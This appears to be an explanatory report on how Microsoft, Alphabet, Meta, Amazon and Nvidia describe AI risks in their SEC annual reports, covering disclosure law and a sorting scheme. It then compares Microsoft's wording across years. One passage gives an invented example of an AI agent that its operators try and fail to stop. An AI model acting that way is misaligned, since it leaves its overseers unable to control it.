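# How Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia describe AI risks to investors

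## What the law makes companies tell investors about risk

Companies listed on American stock exchanges have to publish an annual report for investors that includes a list of what could go badly wrong. Microsoft, Alphabet (the parent of Google), Meta, Amazon and Nvidia all publish one, and all five either build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) or supply the chips it runs on. As a group, they have written far more about AI since 2022, including its misuse and failures, but mostly because these could lead to lawsuits, regulation, costs or lost trust. They have written little or nothing about losing control of AI or about catastrophic harm from it.

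### The 10-K and its parts

Form 10-K is the annual report that companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees the securities markets. Anyone can read it in the SEC's public database. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025), a study of more than 30,000 of these filings, notes that a false or incomplete 10-K can bring SEC enforcement, private lawsuits and even criminal charges. A blog post about AI safety rarely carries these legal risks, so lawyers review a 10-K much more closely.

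Every 10-K follows the same order of numbered items. Item 1A, "Risk Factors", is made up of risk factors, which are passages with headings that each describe something that could hurt the company or its shares. In Item 7, management's discussion and analysis (MD&A), managers explain the year's results and the trends they expect to affect future results. Item 1C, which the SEC added in 2023, covers how the company manages cybersecurity risk and who oversees that work.

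Item 105 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rulebook for everything in a filing outside the financial statements, governs what a company puts in Item 1A of its 10-K. The rule, which FindLaw's *(Item 105) Risk factors* reproduces in full, requires a company to discuss the material factors that make an investment in it "speculative or risky". The company must organise them logically under headings, give each risk a sub-heading that adequately describes it, and explain concisely, in plain English, how the risk affects the company or its securities. The SEC discourages companies from listing risks that could apply to any company. A company that lists them anyway must put them at the end, under the caption "General Risk Factors". If the discussion runs past 15 pages, the company must also put a summary of no more than two pages near the front.

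Item 303 of the same rulebook governs Item 7. It requires managers to describe known trends and uncertainties that have had, or are reasonably likely to have, a material effect on things such as revenue, income or the company's access to cash. The SEC has long treated "reasonably likely" as a lower threshold than "more likely than not" but a higher one than "remote". Item 105 has no such threshold, so a remote hazard can belong in Item 1A, if it is serious enough, but not in Item 7. For AI companies, the natural subject for Item 7 is spending on data centres and chips, which is large and already under way.

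### What counts as material

Both rules depend on the word "material", which the Supreme Court defined in TSC Industries v. Northway (1976). A shareholder had complained that a company left facts out of a document asking shareholders to approve the sale of its assets. The lower court had counted a fact as material if a reasonable shareholder *might* consider it important. The Supreme Court thought this too loose and required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder *would* consider it important in deciding how to vote. Courts have since applied the same test to decisions to buy and sell shares. For events that may never happen, they weigh how likely the event is and how large its effect would be.

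The Court had a practical reason for the stricter verb. Justice Thurgood Marshall warned in the opinion that if every conceivable fact counted, a company afraid of liability would bury shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information". Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, has made that passage a theme of his term. In his January 2026 statement announcing a comprehensive review of the rulebook, *SEC Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, he complained that the regulation draws out a mass of plainly immaterial information along with what is material.

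The test is objective because it depends on what a hypothetical reasonable investor would care about, not on the concerns of a particular shareholder or AI researcher. An investor who believes that advanced AI could kill a great many people may consider it outrageous for a company not to mention the risk. The legal significance of that omission would depend on whether a reasonable investor shares enough of the concern for it to affect a decision about the shares.

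### Whose risk it is

Risk in a 10-K means risk to the company and its shareholders. Item 105 requires a company to describe the factors that make the *investment* risky and explain how each one affects the company or its securities. Atkins has argued for the same reading of materiality in general. In *Remarks by Chair Atkins on Disclosure Reform and Shareholder Proposal Policy* (2026), a speech to corporate secretaries and lawyers, he said that the one interest reasonable investors share is financial returns, and that information is material only if it helps them evaluate those returns. He rejected "double materiality", the idea, familiar from European reporting rules, that a company should also report its own effects on people and the environment. He was speaking for himself and not for the Commission, and other people would define investors' interests more broadly. The disagreement matters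 less for risk factors because Item 105 is already worded in terms of effects on the company and its securities.

Item 105 requires a company to anticipate harm to other people only insofar as that harm would affect the company. Suppose somebody uses a company's AI model to help plan an attack, and people die. The company has to anticipate the effects on itself, such as lawsuits from the victims' families, restrictive laws, lost customers and a lower share price. If it would bear only a small part of the cost, because the law doesn't hold it liable or because nobody can trace the harm back to its model, the risk it has to describe is smaller, however many people were hurt.

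The rule's focus on risks to the company explains much of the tone of these filings. It calls for sentences such as a warning that harmful outputs from a company's AI "could damage our reputation." These sound callous, but they are poor evidence about whether the company's managers care about the people harmed. The rule also allows a company to describe the harm to other people before the consequences for its business. A pharmaceutical company can write that a drug may injure patients and then discuss the lawsuits. An AI developer that thought its models might help someone build a weapon could do the same. The rule therefore explains why companies describe consequences in commercial terms, but not why they would leave out a serious cause of those consequences.

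### Why warnings pay

Risk factors also protect the company that writes them. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 created a safe harbor, or protection from liability, for forward-looking statements such as forecasts and plans. Suppose a company tells investors it expects its AI revenue to grow, but revenue and the share price fall and a shareholder sues for fraud. A court can dismiss the case if the company identified the forecast as forward-looking and accompanied it with "meaningful cautionary statements" giving the important reasons why results might differ. The forecast is also protected if the shareholder can't show that whoever made it knew it was false. An older, judge-made doctrine called "bespeaks caution" works in much the same way. Companies commonly point to Item 1A for the cautionary statements, so a longer Item 1A gives them more protection.

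The protection applies only to statements about the future, so warning that something "may" happen does not protect a company if it has already happened. Vague boilerplate may also fail to count as meaningful. Companies still have a clear incentive to list many risks. Foley & Lardner's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* (2026), a law firm's own account, describes legal teams advising clients to compile exhaustive lists of generic hazards to gain this protection.

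The SEC doesn't seem to have intended risk factor sections to be this long. It first formally required risk factors in 1982, for companies offering new securities, and extended the requirement to annual and quarterly reports in 2005. Atkins was then a commissioner and supported the change. In *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival*, a February 2026 speech, he recalled that he and his colleagues expected two or three pages on "what keeps management up at night". Fortune 500 companies now average 13 pages, according to a count cited by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues. The SEC tried to shorten the sections with *Modernization of Regulation S-K Items 101, 103, and 105* (2020), which introduced the summary requirement and the separate caption for general risks. According to Atkins, many companies kept the long version and added the summary, and the section got longer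 at many large companies.

AI disclosures have followed this pattern. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues searched five years of 10-Ks for AI-related words and found that the share of companies mentioning AI in their risk factors rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024, with most of the rise after 2022. Legal and competitive risks came up most often, and many of the statements were generic. They also found that 26% of all companies mentioned AI in their risk factors but not in the description of their business. They suggest that firms with little AI of their own may still see significant risks in it. That could be so, but copying explains the finding at least as well, since Atkins says he hears of companies that include a disclosure simply because a peer has it.

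The appearance of an AI hazard in Item 1A of the five companies' filings is therefore weak evidence that managers are very worried about it. Its absence is somewhat more informative, because adding a sentence takes almost no effort and might one day help the company win a lawsuit. Still, lawyers add the risks they expect shareholders to sue over, which aren't necessarily the most dangerous ones. Complete silence also gives companies some protection in court. In Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners (2024), the Supreme Court held that private shareholders cannot use the SEC's main anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5(b), to sue over a pure omission. They need a statement that the omission made misleading. The SEC itself can still act against a company that leaves out something the rules require.

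### Updates during the year

Companies file a 10-K once a year and a 10-Q for each of the first three quarters; the 10-K covers the fourth. The 10-Q also has a section for risk factors, but companies need only report material changes there. According to a guide from Lexis Practice Advisor, they don't have to repeat risks that have stayed the same. New language about AI can therefore appear in a 10-Q months before it appears in a 10-K, so the date of the 10-K is only the latest date by which the company had adopted the language.

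Companies may be allowed to report less often. In May 2026 the SEC published a *Proposal to Allow Optional Semiannual Reporting*, under which a company could replace its three 10-Qs with one half-yearly Form 10-S. The new form would require the same narrative disclosures. BCLP's *SEC proposes option for semiannual reporting by public companies* notes that these include material changes in risk factors. The change was still a proposal in late November, when four accounting scholars criticised it in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026).

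### Has the SEC changed the risk-factor rule?

In September 2025, SEC Chairman Atkins told reporters that the agency wanted to curtail risk-factor sections because risk-averse lawyers "dump the kitchen sink in", according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Chairman Atkins Eyes More Limited Corporate Risk Reporting* (2025). By November 2026, though, the SEC had not proposed amending Item 105. The proposal it issued that month, *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), would amend six other items of Regulation S-K.

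Atkins raised two ideas in his February speech. The first was a standing list of risks common to most companies, published outside the annual report, which a company could refer to instead of writing its own version. The second was a new safe harbor that would protect a company from liability for failing to disclose the effects of publicised events that are reasonably likely to affect most companies. The US Chamber of Commerce backed such a safe harbor. Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, objected that when many companies share a risk, investors most need to know how each one is exposed and what it plans to do, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Move to Trim Corporate Risks Galvanizes Safe Harbor Debate*. AI-assisted cyberattacks illustrate this objection. A wave of them might affect most companies, and so might fall within the safe harbor,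 but the company whose model the attackers used would be in a very different position from the rest.

*Enhancing the Public Company Reporting Framework* (2026), which the SEC proposed in May, would limit the fullest reporting requirements to companies with at least $2 billion of publicly traded shares and five years of reporting history, about 19% of those that file. The others would no longer have to include risk factors in their 10-Ks and 10-Qs, according to National Law Review's *SEC Proposes Changes to Public Company Filer Status Framework* (2026). Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, urged the SEC not to adopt the plan in its current form, arguing that it would make an exemption meant for small and new companies the norm. Nothing would change for Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia, which are all far above the threshold.

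The 2020 version of Item 105 took effect on 9 November 2020, more than a year before the earliest filing compared here, and its text stayed the same across all the filings. A rule change therefore cannot explain why the five companies changed their wording about AI. Pressure from the SEC may have contributed. Under its previous chair, Gary Gensler, the agency repeatedly warned companies against exaggerating their use of AI and wanted them to describe AI risks more specifically.

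### The five companies and their filings

Microsoft sells AI through its Azure cloud service and its Copilot assistants, and is a major investor in OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Alphabet builds the Gemini models, puts them into Google's search engine and other products, and designs its own AI chips. Meta trains models for Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and has released many of them for anyone to download. Amazon Web Services rents out computing power and access to AI models from Amazon and other developers. Amazon is also a major investor in the AI developer Anthropic. Nvidia designs the chips that developers use to train and run most frontier models.

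The baseline for each company is its last 10-K before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

| Company | Fiscal year ends | Last 10-K before ChatGPT | Latest 10-K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 30 June | July 2022 (year to June 2022) | July 2026 (year to June 2026) |
| Alphabet | 31 December | February 2022 (year to December 2021) | February 2026 (year to December 2025) |
| Meta | 31 December | February 2022 (year to December 2021) | January 2026 (year to December 2025) |
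| Amazon | 31 December | February 2022 (year to December 2021) | February 2026 (year to December 2025) |
| Nvidia | Last Sunday in January | March 2022 (year to January 2022) | February 2026 (year to January 2026) |

Each company filed three more 10-Ks between the two in its row. This report identifies filings by the month they were filed, because "fiscal 2026" covers different months at Microsoft and Nvidia, and the other three companies have not yet reported on 2026. For example, "Alphabet's February 2026 filing" refers to Alphabet's *Form 10-K* (2026), filed on 5 February.

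The companies' staggered filing dates affect comparisons of both their first reports after ChatGPT's release and their latest ones. Alphabet, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia filed their first within about three months of the release, when their lawyers had had little time to think about it, while Microsoft had until July 2023. Microsoft's latest report is also about five months newer than the other four companies' reports. If it contains a warning about AI that theirs lack, the difference in dates may be the only reason.

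## How to sort risk statements and compare them across years

A typical risk factor warns of two events, a possible problem and the harm it may then cause the company. Both sides in a Supreme Court case about Facebook (now Meta) described risk factors this way. In a joint 2024 brief, the Justice Department and the SEC cited as an example a heading in Facebook's February 2017 filing, which warned that improper access to data could harm the company's reputation and business.

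A risk's cause and its effect on the company are easy to confuse because warnings about very different hazards end in nearly the same words. In "Misuse may harm our reputation", misuse is the cause and reputational harm is the effect. A company could also write "a pandemic started with the help of our model may harm our reputation". Sorting statements only by effect would group that warning with one about rude chatbot answers.

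### Four questions for each statement

The same four questions work for every company and every year:

1. What goes wrong?
2. Whom does it hurt?
3. What does it cost the company?
4. Does the company say that it may happen (hypothetical wording) or that it has happened (experienced wording)?

The first question has six possible answers, shown here with invented examples.

| What goes wrong | Example |
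| --- | --- |
| Competition | A rival may release a better model. |
| Law | A new AI statute may raise our costs. |
| Malfunction | Our chatbot may give wrong medical advice. |
| Misuse | Criminals may use our model to write malware. |
| Loss of control | We may be unable to stop an AI system that acts against our instructions. |
| Catastrophe | An attack planned with our model may kill thousands of people. |

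Catastrophe describes the size of the harm, so a statement in that row usually belongs in another row too. The invented example in that row is also misuse. The difference between malfunction and loss of control is whether people can still step in. An AI agent (a system that takes actions by itself) that deletes the wrong files has malfunctioned, but if its operators try to stop it and can't, they have lost control of it.

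Competition and law can each be a cause or a consequence. Competition is the cause when a rival releases a better model. If customers leave because the company's own model keeps making things up, the cause is malfunction and the loss of customers is a competitive consequence. Similarly, law is the cause when a new statute raises a company's costs, which can happen even if its AI works perfectly, but a defamation suit is a consequence of something the AI wrote.

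One question can have several answers for the same statement, or none. The answers should come from the company's own words and what they plainly imply. For example, a warning about defamation implies that somebody is defamed, but a warning about "AI issues" doesn't imply a cyberattack, even if the company's lawyers had one in mind.

### Alphabet's AI factor, sentence by sentence

Alphabet's February 2026 filing has a standalone AI factor, meaning a risk factor whose heading is about AI. The heading lists "reputational harm and increased liability exposure" as results of "issues" in developing and using AI, and five sentences follow it.

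| Sentence, in summary | What goes wrong | Whom it hurts | Cost to Alphabet | Wording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. AI products may raise problems such as harmful content, inaccuracy, discrimination, defamation and infringement of intellectual property. | Malfunction, law | Users, children, people defamed or discriminated against, rights holders (implied) | None stated | Hypothetical |
| 2. These and other challenges could bring competitive harm, regulatory action, liability and damage to the brand. | Nothing new (refers to sentence 1) | Alphabet | Competitive, legal, reputational | Hypothetical |
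| 3. Some uses of AI will present ethical issues and may affect society broadly. | Not specified | Society | None stated | Prediction ("will"), then hypothetical ("may") |
| 4. Alphabet has invested heavily in development and testing but may not catch every failure in time. | Malfunction | Not specified | Spending | Experienced for the spending, hypothetical for the failures |
| 5. Unintended consequences, uses or customisation may harm human rights, privacy or employment, and lead to lawsuits and scrutiny. | Malfunction, possibly misuse | People whose rights, privacy or jobs suffer | Legal, reputational, financial | Hypothetical |

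Malfunction appears as a cause in three of the five sentences, law in one and possible misuse in one, while two sentences add no specific cause. Competition appears only as a cost. No sentence mentions loss of control or catastrophe. Three sentences mention or imply harm to people outside the company, and three state a cost to Alphabet. The only thing Alphabet says has already happened is its own spending. It does not say anywhere in the risk factor that its AI has already harmed anyone.

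Some of these labels are debatable. In sentence 5, an unintended "customization" could be a criminal removing a model's safeguards or an honest customer adapting it to an untested task, so a strict reader would count no misuse at all. In sentence 1, harmful content could come from a faulty model or from a user who set out to produce it. Infringement counts as law because developers choose to train models on other people's work, so nothing has malfunctioned.

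Sorting the sentences only by consequence for the company would put two under legal trouble, two under reputation and one under competition, but it would leave out malfunction, the most common cause.

These totals cover only the standalone AI risk factor, so they can miss hazards that a company mentions in other parts of the filing. For example, Alphabet warns elsewhere in the same Item 1A that its growing use of AI may create "increased potential for misuse and abuse", and that attackers increasingly use AI.

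### How researchers sorted statements from 50 companies

Besides counting mentions of AI, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sorted a small sample of statements by hand. They used filings for 2024 from 50 companies: the ten largest listed US technology companies, 20 chosen at random, and 20 that had mentioned AI in their risk factors for the first time without mentioning it in the description of their business. Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia made up half of the technology group. The search produced 495 sentences, and the researchers kept 444 after removing headings and remarks that described no risk.

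They labelled each sentence as legal, competitive, reputational or societal, or as more than one of these. They then sorted the societal sentences into categories from the MIT AI Risk Taxonomy, such as misinformation, malicious use and system failures. The taxonomy was compiled from more than 60 earlier frameworks.

Two of the researchers labelled the sentences independently. They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. It equals the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.82 for societal risks, 0.80 for legal, 0.75 for reputational and 0.60 for competitive. The two researchers agreed on 82% of sentences for competitive risks, but the kappa implies that they would have agreed on about 55% by chance. Competition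 may have been harder to label because it can be either a cause of harm or the harm itself. Kappa was lower for reputational risks than for legal ones, even though raw agreement was higher (95.5% against 90%). Few sentences mention reputation, so two people who nearly always answered "no" would agree on most sentences by chance.

The researchers report these average numbers of sentences per filing:

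| Group | Legal | Competitive | Reputational | Societal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten largest technology companies | 17 | 11 | 2 | 8 |
| Random companies | 8 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Companies mentioning AI only as a risk | 9 | 6 | 2 | 3 |

These figures are more reliable as a ranking than as exact counts. The 444 sentences in 50 filings average about nine per filing, yet the reported average across all the companies is 11 per filing for legal sentences alone. The researchers may have counted a sentence once for each sub-label, or averaged only over companies that mentioned the risk.

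The ranking needs careful interpretation because the categories mix causes with consequences. Most of the societal categories describe what went wrong, while legal and reputational risks are mostly what happens to the company afterward. Alphabet's second sentence would count as legal, competitive and reputational without introducing any new hazard. Because Item 105 requires companies to explain how each risk affects them, their lawyers will attach legal consequences to almost any risk. The large number of legal sentences is therefore weak evidence that companies worry more about the law than about malfunction or misuse.

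On severe risks, the researchers found no sentence in any of the three groups about AI having dangerous capabilities. Their breakdown also shows none about AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human values, the category closest to loss of control. The breakdown can't show whether any company warned of catastrophic misuse, because the taxonomy puts cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm in a single category. Twenty-seven of the 50 companies had a sentence in that category, and the researchers' examples are about cyberattacks and fraud.

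Whether a risk is recorded as absent also depends on how much a company must write about it before a coder counts it. The researchers report no disclosures about AI displacing workers. But a sentence in Alphabet's January 2024 filing lists "employment" among the things its AI tools may negatively affect, and its February 2026 filing repeats that sentence. The researchers read a filing from between these two, which very probably had the sentence as well. They may have thought that one word in a list was too little to count.

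They also noticed that the technology companies tend to attribute harm to third parties, such as people who misuse a model or suppliers of faulty data, and rarely acknowledge their own part in building systems that fail. Their examples include two sentences from Meta. The observation is plausible, but they didn't count how often this happened, so we can't tell from it whether one company does it more than another.

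The researchers acknowledge that 50 companies is a small sample, that keyword searches may miss relevant sentences, and that they had no systematic measure of boilerplate. They hand-sorted only one year of filings, so they can't use their categories to track change over time. They also report agreement only for the four broad labels, not for the finer labels behind the findings on dangerous capabilities and employment.

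Language models can sort far more text than people can, but less reliably. In *The AI Risk Observatory*, Jaworski and Sutton (2026) used one to classify AI statements in 9,821 annual reports from companies listed in the UK, and compared its labels with a person's on 474 passages. Across ten types of AI risk, the model and the person agreed on average on only a third of the labels that either had assigned. Much of the disagreement came from extra labels that the model added, many of them valid. With only five companies, reading every passage is feasible and avoids much of this noise.

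### "May happen" and "has happened"

The wording matters legally because a company can mislead investors by calling something possible when it has already occurred. Facebook is the best-known example. In 2015 The Guardian reported that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had collected data on Facebook users. Facebook found that the firm had broken its rules and told it to delete the data, but didn't publish that finding. In its February 2017 filing, Facebook wrote that third parties' poor security practices could lead to misuse of user data. When newspapers reported the full story in March 2018, Facebook's shares fell nearly 18% within a week. In 2019 the SEC sued Facebook over the hypothetical phrasing, and Facebook paid $100 million to settle.

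Facebook's shareholders also sued, and in 2023 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, let most of their claims about the risk factors go ahead. According to Justia's *Amalgamated Bank v. Facebook, Inc* (2023), the judges followed a 2021 ruling against Alphabet, which had left its privacy warnings unchanged after discovering a flaw that exposed users' data on its social network, Google+. Bracewell's *Triggers and Risks* (2025) reports that the Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal, then dismissed it on 22 November 2024 without deciding the question.

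The Justice Department and the SEC had sided with the shareholders. Their brief compares Facebook to an estate agent who tells a buyer that a rise in crime could reduce a house's value, without mentioning a recent wave of burglaries nearby. But they didn't argue that a company must disclose everything that has ever gone wrong. Someone who says that rain would cancel next month's concert doesn't mislead anyone by leaving out yesterday's rain. In their view, a warning that something "could" happen is misleading if a reasonable investor would take it to mean that the event hadn't happened, and would think the event important for the company's prospects.

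Facebook argued that risk factors are only about the future, and one of the three Ninth Circuit judges would have dismissed the claims about them. Some other courts have suggested that such claims require the company to have known that the past event was almost certain to hurt its business. The government saw a broad judicial consensus behind the Ninth Circuit's approach, but *Navigating Risk Factor Disclosures* (Kocinski, 2025) calls it an outlier. For Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia, the Ninth Circuit's view matters most because all five have their headquarters in California or Washington state, which it covers.

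In its July 2025 filing, Microsoft wrote about what could follow "if we enable or offer AI solutions that have unintended consequences". In its July 2026 filing, it wrote, "We have experienced, and expect to continue to experience," such consequences. Microsoft now says the unintended consequences have happened, but still says only that they "may" lead to controversy or regulatory action and "could" hurt its business.

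Experienced wording is stronger evidence than hypothetical wording because a company that says something happened is stating a fact that a court can check. But the problem may not be new. Microsoft doesn't say when the incidents took place or how serious they were, and some may have happened before July 2025. Its lawyers could have changed the sentence because of the rulings on Facebook and Alphabet, without any new incident. A company may also use hypothetical wording even after something has happened, because it can leave out events it considers minor.

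Some companies also say in their filings that any past events they mention are only examples. A count of the incidents in such a filing is therefore not a usable record of what went wrong, and it is harder to infer anything from an incident the company leaves out. On the government's reading, such a disclaimer wouldn't automatically excuse a misleading "could", since that depends on the context and on how important the past event was.

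Annual reports seldom describe AI incidents. Jaworski and Sutton checked by hand every passage that a language model had flagged in 9,821 UK reports, and found that only four reports described harm AI had already caused. They think this almost certainly reflects where companies report incidents, not how often incidents occur.

### How comparisons between years go wrong

Counting keywords is quick, and nearly everything it finds is relevant. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues checked 385 of their matches, two had nothing to do with AI. Their search counted only sentences that contained one of their terms, such as "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" or "chatbot", and they didn't measure how many relevant sentences it missed.

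That rule works for Alphabet's AI factor, where all five sentences contain "AI", but not for Microsoft's. Of the 16 sentences in the AI factor of Microsoft's July 2026 filing, five contain none of the terms, including a warning that datasets may be biased or inaccurate. In July 2025 Microsoft had warned in one sentence that AI solutions might be controversial because of their effect on human rights, privacy or employment. A year later it split that sentence in two, and the one that lists those subjects refers to "these outcomes" without mentioning AI. A keyword search would make it look as if the factor no longer connected AI with employment. Jaworski and Sutton reduced this problem by collecting the two paragraphs on either side of each keyword, though they would miss a report that refers only to "intelligent systems".

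Companies also move passages within their filings from year to year. In Alphabet's January 2024 filing, the AI factor came second under the heading "Risks Related to our Industry", and in February 2026 it came first. Someone who compared only the opening of that part would mistake the move for a new warning about AI. Putting the factor first may mean that Alphabet now considers it more important, but Item 105 doesn't require companies to rank their risks.

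Readers can easily mistake old wording for new. Alphabet's statement that AI may have "broad effects on society" was already in the January 2024 filing, though it could sound like a response to the powerful models of 2026. The five sentences are almost the same in both filings, apart from small changes such as two additions to the list of problems in the first sentence. A fair comparison matches each AI sentence with its closest counterpart anywhere in the earlier filing and counts it as new only if there is none.

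A new sentence can still tell investors very little. Jaworski and Sutton graded statements as boilerplate, moderate or substantive. "AI is a rapidly evolving technology that may impact our business" is boilerplate, because any company could print it. "AI regulation may affect our compliance obligations" is moderate, because it identifies an area of risk. A substantive statement must explain how the risk works and give concrete details, such as how much money a company has set aside to make three specific systems comply with a law.

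The share of UK reports mentioning AI risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025, but only 4.3% of the 2025 reports were substantive. UK disclosure rules differ from American ones, and a language model did the grading, so the figures don't transfer directly to 10-Ks. On this scale, Alphabet's AI risk factor is moderate at best. It lists several kinds of harm but doesn't name a product, explain how any harm would occur or describe a specific safeguard.

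Published totals also depend on which companies the researchers include and what they count. The Conference Board (2025) found that the share of S&P 500 companies disclosing AI-related risks rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found a much lower share, 43%, for 2024, but they included all companies filing 10-Ks, not just the large ones in the S&P 500. Autonomy's *Their capital at risk* (2025) reports that 380 S&P 500 companies had "added or expanded upon" AI risks in the past year. That total counts changes, so it would include a company that added a sentence to a short AI warning but not one that left a long warning unchanged.

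## Microsoft's filings, 2022 to 2026

Microsoft's standalone AI risk factor grew only from 13 sentences in July 2023 to 16 in July 2026, and most of the hazards in the latest version were already in the earlier one. The biggest change came in July 2026, when Microsoft went from saying that its AI might have unintended consequences to saying that it had. In the rest of its risk factors, Microsoft has added far more about the cost of AI than about its dangers. It doesn't warn that people could lose control of an AI system or that AI could cause a catastrophe.

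### The AI factor up to July 2025

Microsoft's 10-K has included a risk factor about AI since the 2018 filing, which predates ChatGPT. The first version covered flawed algorithms and biased data. The passages on cyberattacks, cloud costs and business alliances now also include warnings about AI, which they did not in the July 2022 filing.

By the July 2023 filing, the first after ChatGPT's release, Microsoft was warning of flawed algorithms and training methods, datasets that were biased, too broad or too small, and AI-generated content that was offensive, illegal or otherwise harmful. It also warned that poor development or deployment practices by Microsoft or other companies could cause incidents that harm "individuals, customers, or society". Microsoft has kept that phrase in every filing since. It is the risk factor's plainest statement that other people could get hurt, but it doesn't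 specify how or how badly, so harm to "society" could mean biased hiring software or a great many deaths.

The changes in the July 2024 filing were mostly legal. Microsoft mentioned existing copyright claims, the European Union's AI Act and the US executive order on AI. It also added AI that violates its own "responsible AI policies and practices" as a risk to its reputation. In the same filing, Microsoft described its internal system for keeping up with regulation, which by then covered responsible AI, privacy, digital safety and cybersecurity.

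Microsoft first mentioned AI agents in the risk factor in its July 2025 filing. In 2023 and 2024 it had written only that people may need to review certain outputs. In 2025 it extended this to inputs, "including for agentic AI systems that can take actions autonomously". It also added "deployment" to the factor's heading and noted that countries increasingly disagree about how to handle AI's effects.

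In its 2023 filing, Microsoft warned that internet-connected devices "may increasingly affect personal health and safety". In 2024 it broadened the warning to all its products, explaining that customers might deploy them, including its AI products, in high-risk scenarios. In 2025 it kept the high-risk scenarios but dropped the sentence about health and safety, and it didn't restore the sentence in 2026. That sentence was about as close as Microsoft came to writing that its AI could physically injure someone. This risk seems unlikely to have shrunk as more customers adopted AI.

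### July 2025 and July 2026 side by side

The heading stayed the same in Microsoft's July 2026 filing, and so did the number of sentences, but Microsoft rewrote much of the text.

| Subject | July 2025 | July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opening | Microsoft envisions AI making its customers more productive. | The growing scale of AI "amplifies challenges". |
| Who develops the AI | Microsoft or others, including OpenAI | Microsoft or third parties |
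| Flaws | "AI algorithms or training methodologies" may be flawed. | "Our AI models" and the methods used to train them may be flawed. |
| Data and content | Data may be biased or inaccurate, and content may be harmful. | Same |
| Poor practices | They could harm "individuals, customers, or society". | Same |
| Human involvement | People may need to review some inputs and outputs, including for agents. | Adds "or other forms of human oversight" |
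| Companion AI | Not mentioned | Users may come to depend on it in harmful ways. |
| Where legal and other risks come from | Intellectual property, privacy, and claims about training and outputs | Adds product liability, "AI model and system capabilities" and "system behavior" |
| Effects on society | May be broad | May be "broad or uneven", including for vulnerable groups |
| Unintended consequences, unforeseen uses, breaches of Microsoft's AI policies | Hypothetical ("if") | Experienced |

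Microsoft now writes that "our AI models" may be flawed. The change in wording is small, but it departs from the habit of attributing harm to third parties, which Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues noticed among technology companies.

Companion AI is the only wholly new hazard in the risk factor. Microsoft similarly warns in another risk factor that conversational or emotionally engaging AI "may present distinct risks for children and adolescents". The companion hazard does not fit well under misuse or malfunction, because a companion that keeps lonely users talking for hours may be working as its designers intended. In July 2026, Microsoft also added AI companions to its list of areas that governments regulate and product liability to its list of legal risks, so new laws and possible lawsuits may have prompted the warning.

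Microsoft doesn't explain what it means by "AI model and system capabilities". The phrase could refer to dangerously capable models, but it could just as easily refer to a model that can't do what a customer paid for. The first meaning would be notable because Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found nothing on dangerous capabilities in 50 companies' filings for 2024.

### From "if" to "we have experienced"

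In its July 2026 filing, Microsoft changed a sentence to say that it had experienced instances in which AI solutions produced unintended consequences, customers or partners used or customised them in unforeseen ways, or the solutions operated "in a manner inconsistent with our responsible AI policies and practices".

Microsoft joins the three with "or", so on a strict reading it admits to at least one of them, but not necessarily all. Investors can't tell from this wording whether what went wrong was an embarrassing chatbot answer or a serious injury.

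Did a particular incident prompt the change? The rest of the filing suggests a broader legal clean-up, because Microsoft made the same kind of change to subjects that have nothing to do with its AI products:

- In July 2025 malicious actors "may employ" the supply chain to plant malware. In July 2026 they "have and may continue to" exploit it.
- In July 2025 component shortages "may increase" costs. In July 2026 they "have and may".
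- In July 2024 software products "may experience" quality problems. In July 2025 they "have and may in the future", and in July 2026 Microsoft extended that sentence to AI products.

In July 2026, Microsoft also added a disclaimer to the start of its risk factors saying that any past events it mentions are only examples. It may have done so after its lawyers checked the filing for risks that were described as hypothetical but had already happened. The rulings against Facebook and Alphabet gave them good reason to check.

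This makes the new sentence weaker evidence that Microsoft's AI became more troublesome between July 2025 and July 2026. The July 2025 filing more likely understated problems that had already occurred.

### Misuse

Microsoft added its general warning about AI misuse sometime between July 2022 and July 2024. In the July 2024 filing, it wrote that people might use its AI systems in "unintended or inappropriate" ways. It also wrote that some users might commit payment fraud, mine cryptocurrency or launch cyberattacks through its cloud services. In July 2025, it changed "cloud-based services" to "cloud-based and AI services", in effect extending that warning to cyberattacks launched through Microsoft's AI.

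The version in the July 2026 filing is shorter and vaguer. Microsoft warns that customers, users or "malicious actors" may misuse its cloud and AI products for fraudulent, abusive or unlawful purposes, and that it may fail to prevent this. The mention of malicious actors is new, and Microsoft added regulatory scrutiny and service disruptions to the possible consequences. But it removed every example, including cyberattacks. The new wording is broad enough to cover using a model to design a weapon or to cheat on an essay. Microsoft does not say in any of the three versions who besides the company would be hurt.

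Microsoft has never given the warning its own heading. In all three filings, it appears at the end of a risk factor about succeeding in the cloud and AI business, where an investor who skims the headings would miss it.

Elsewhere in its filings, Microsoft has warned since at least July 2023 that users may impersonate people with AI or generate harmful or illegal content with its services. In July 2026 it also wrote that growing use of AI agents could make it harder to stop outsiders from copying data in bulk from LinkedIn and its other products.

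### AI-assisted attacks and AI-written code

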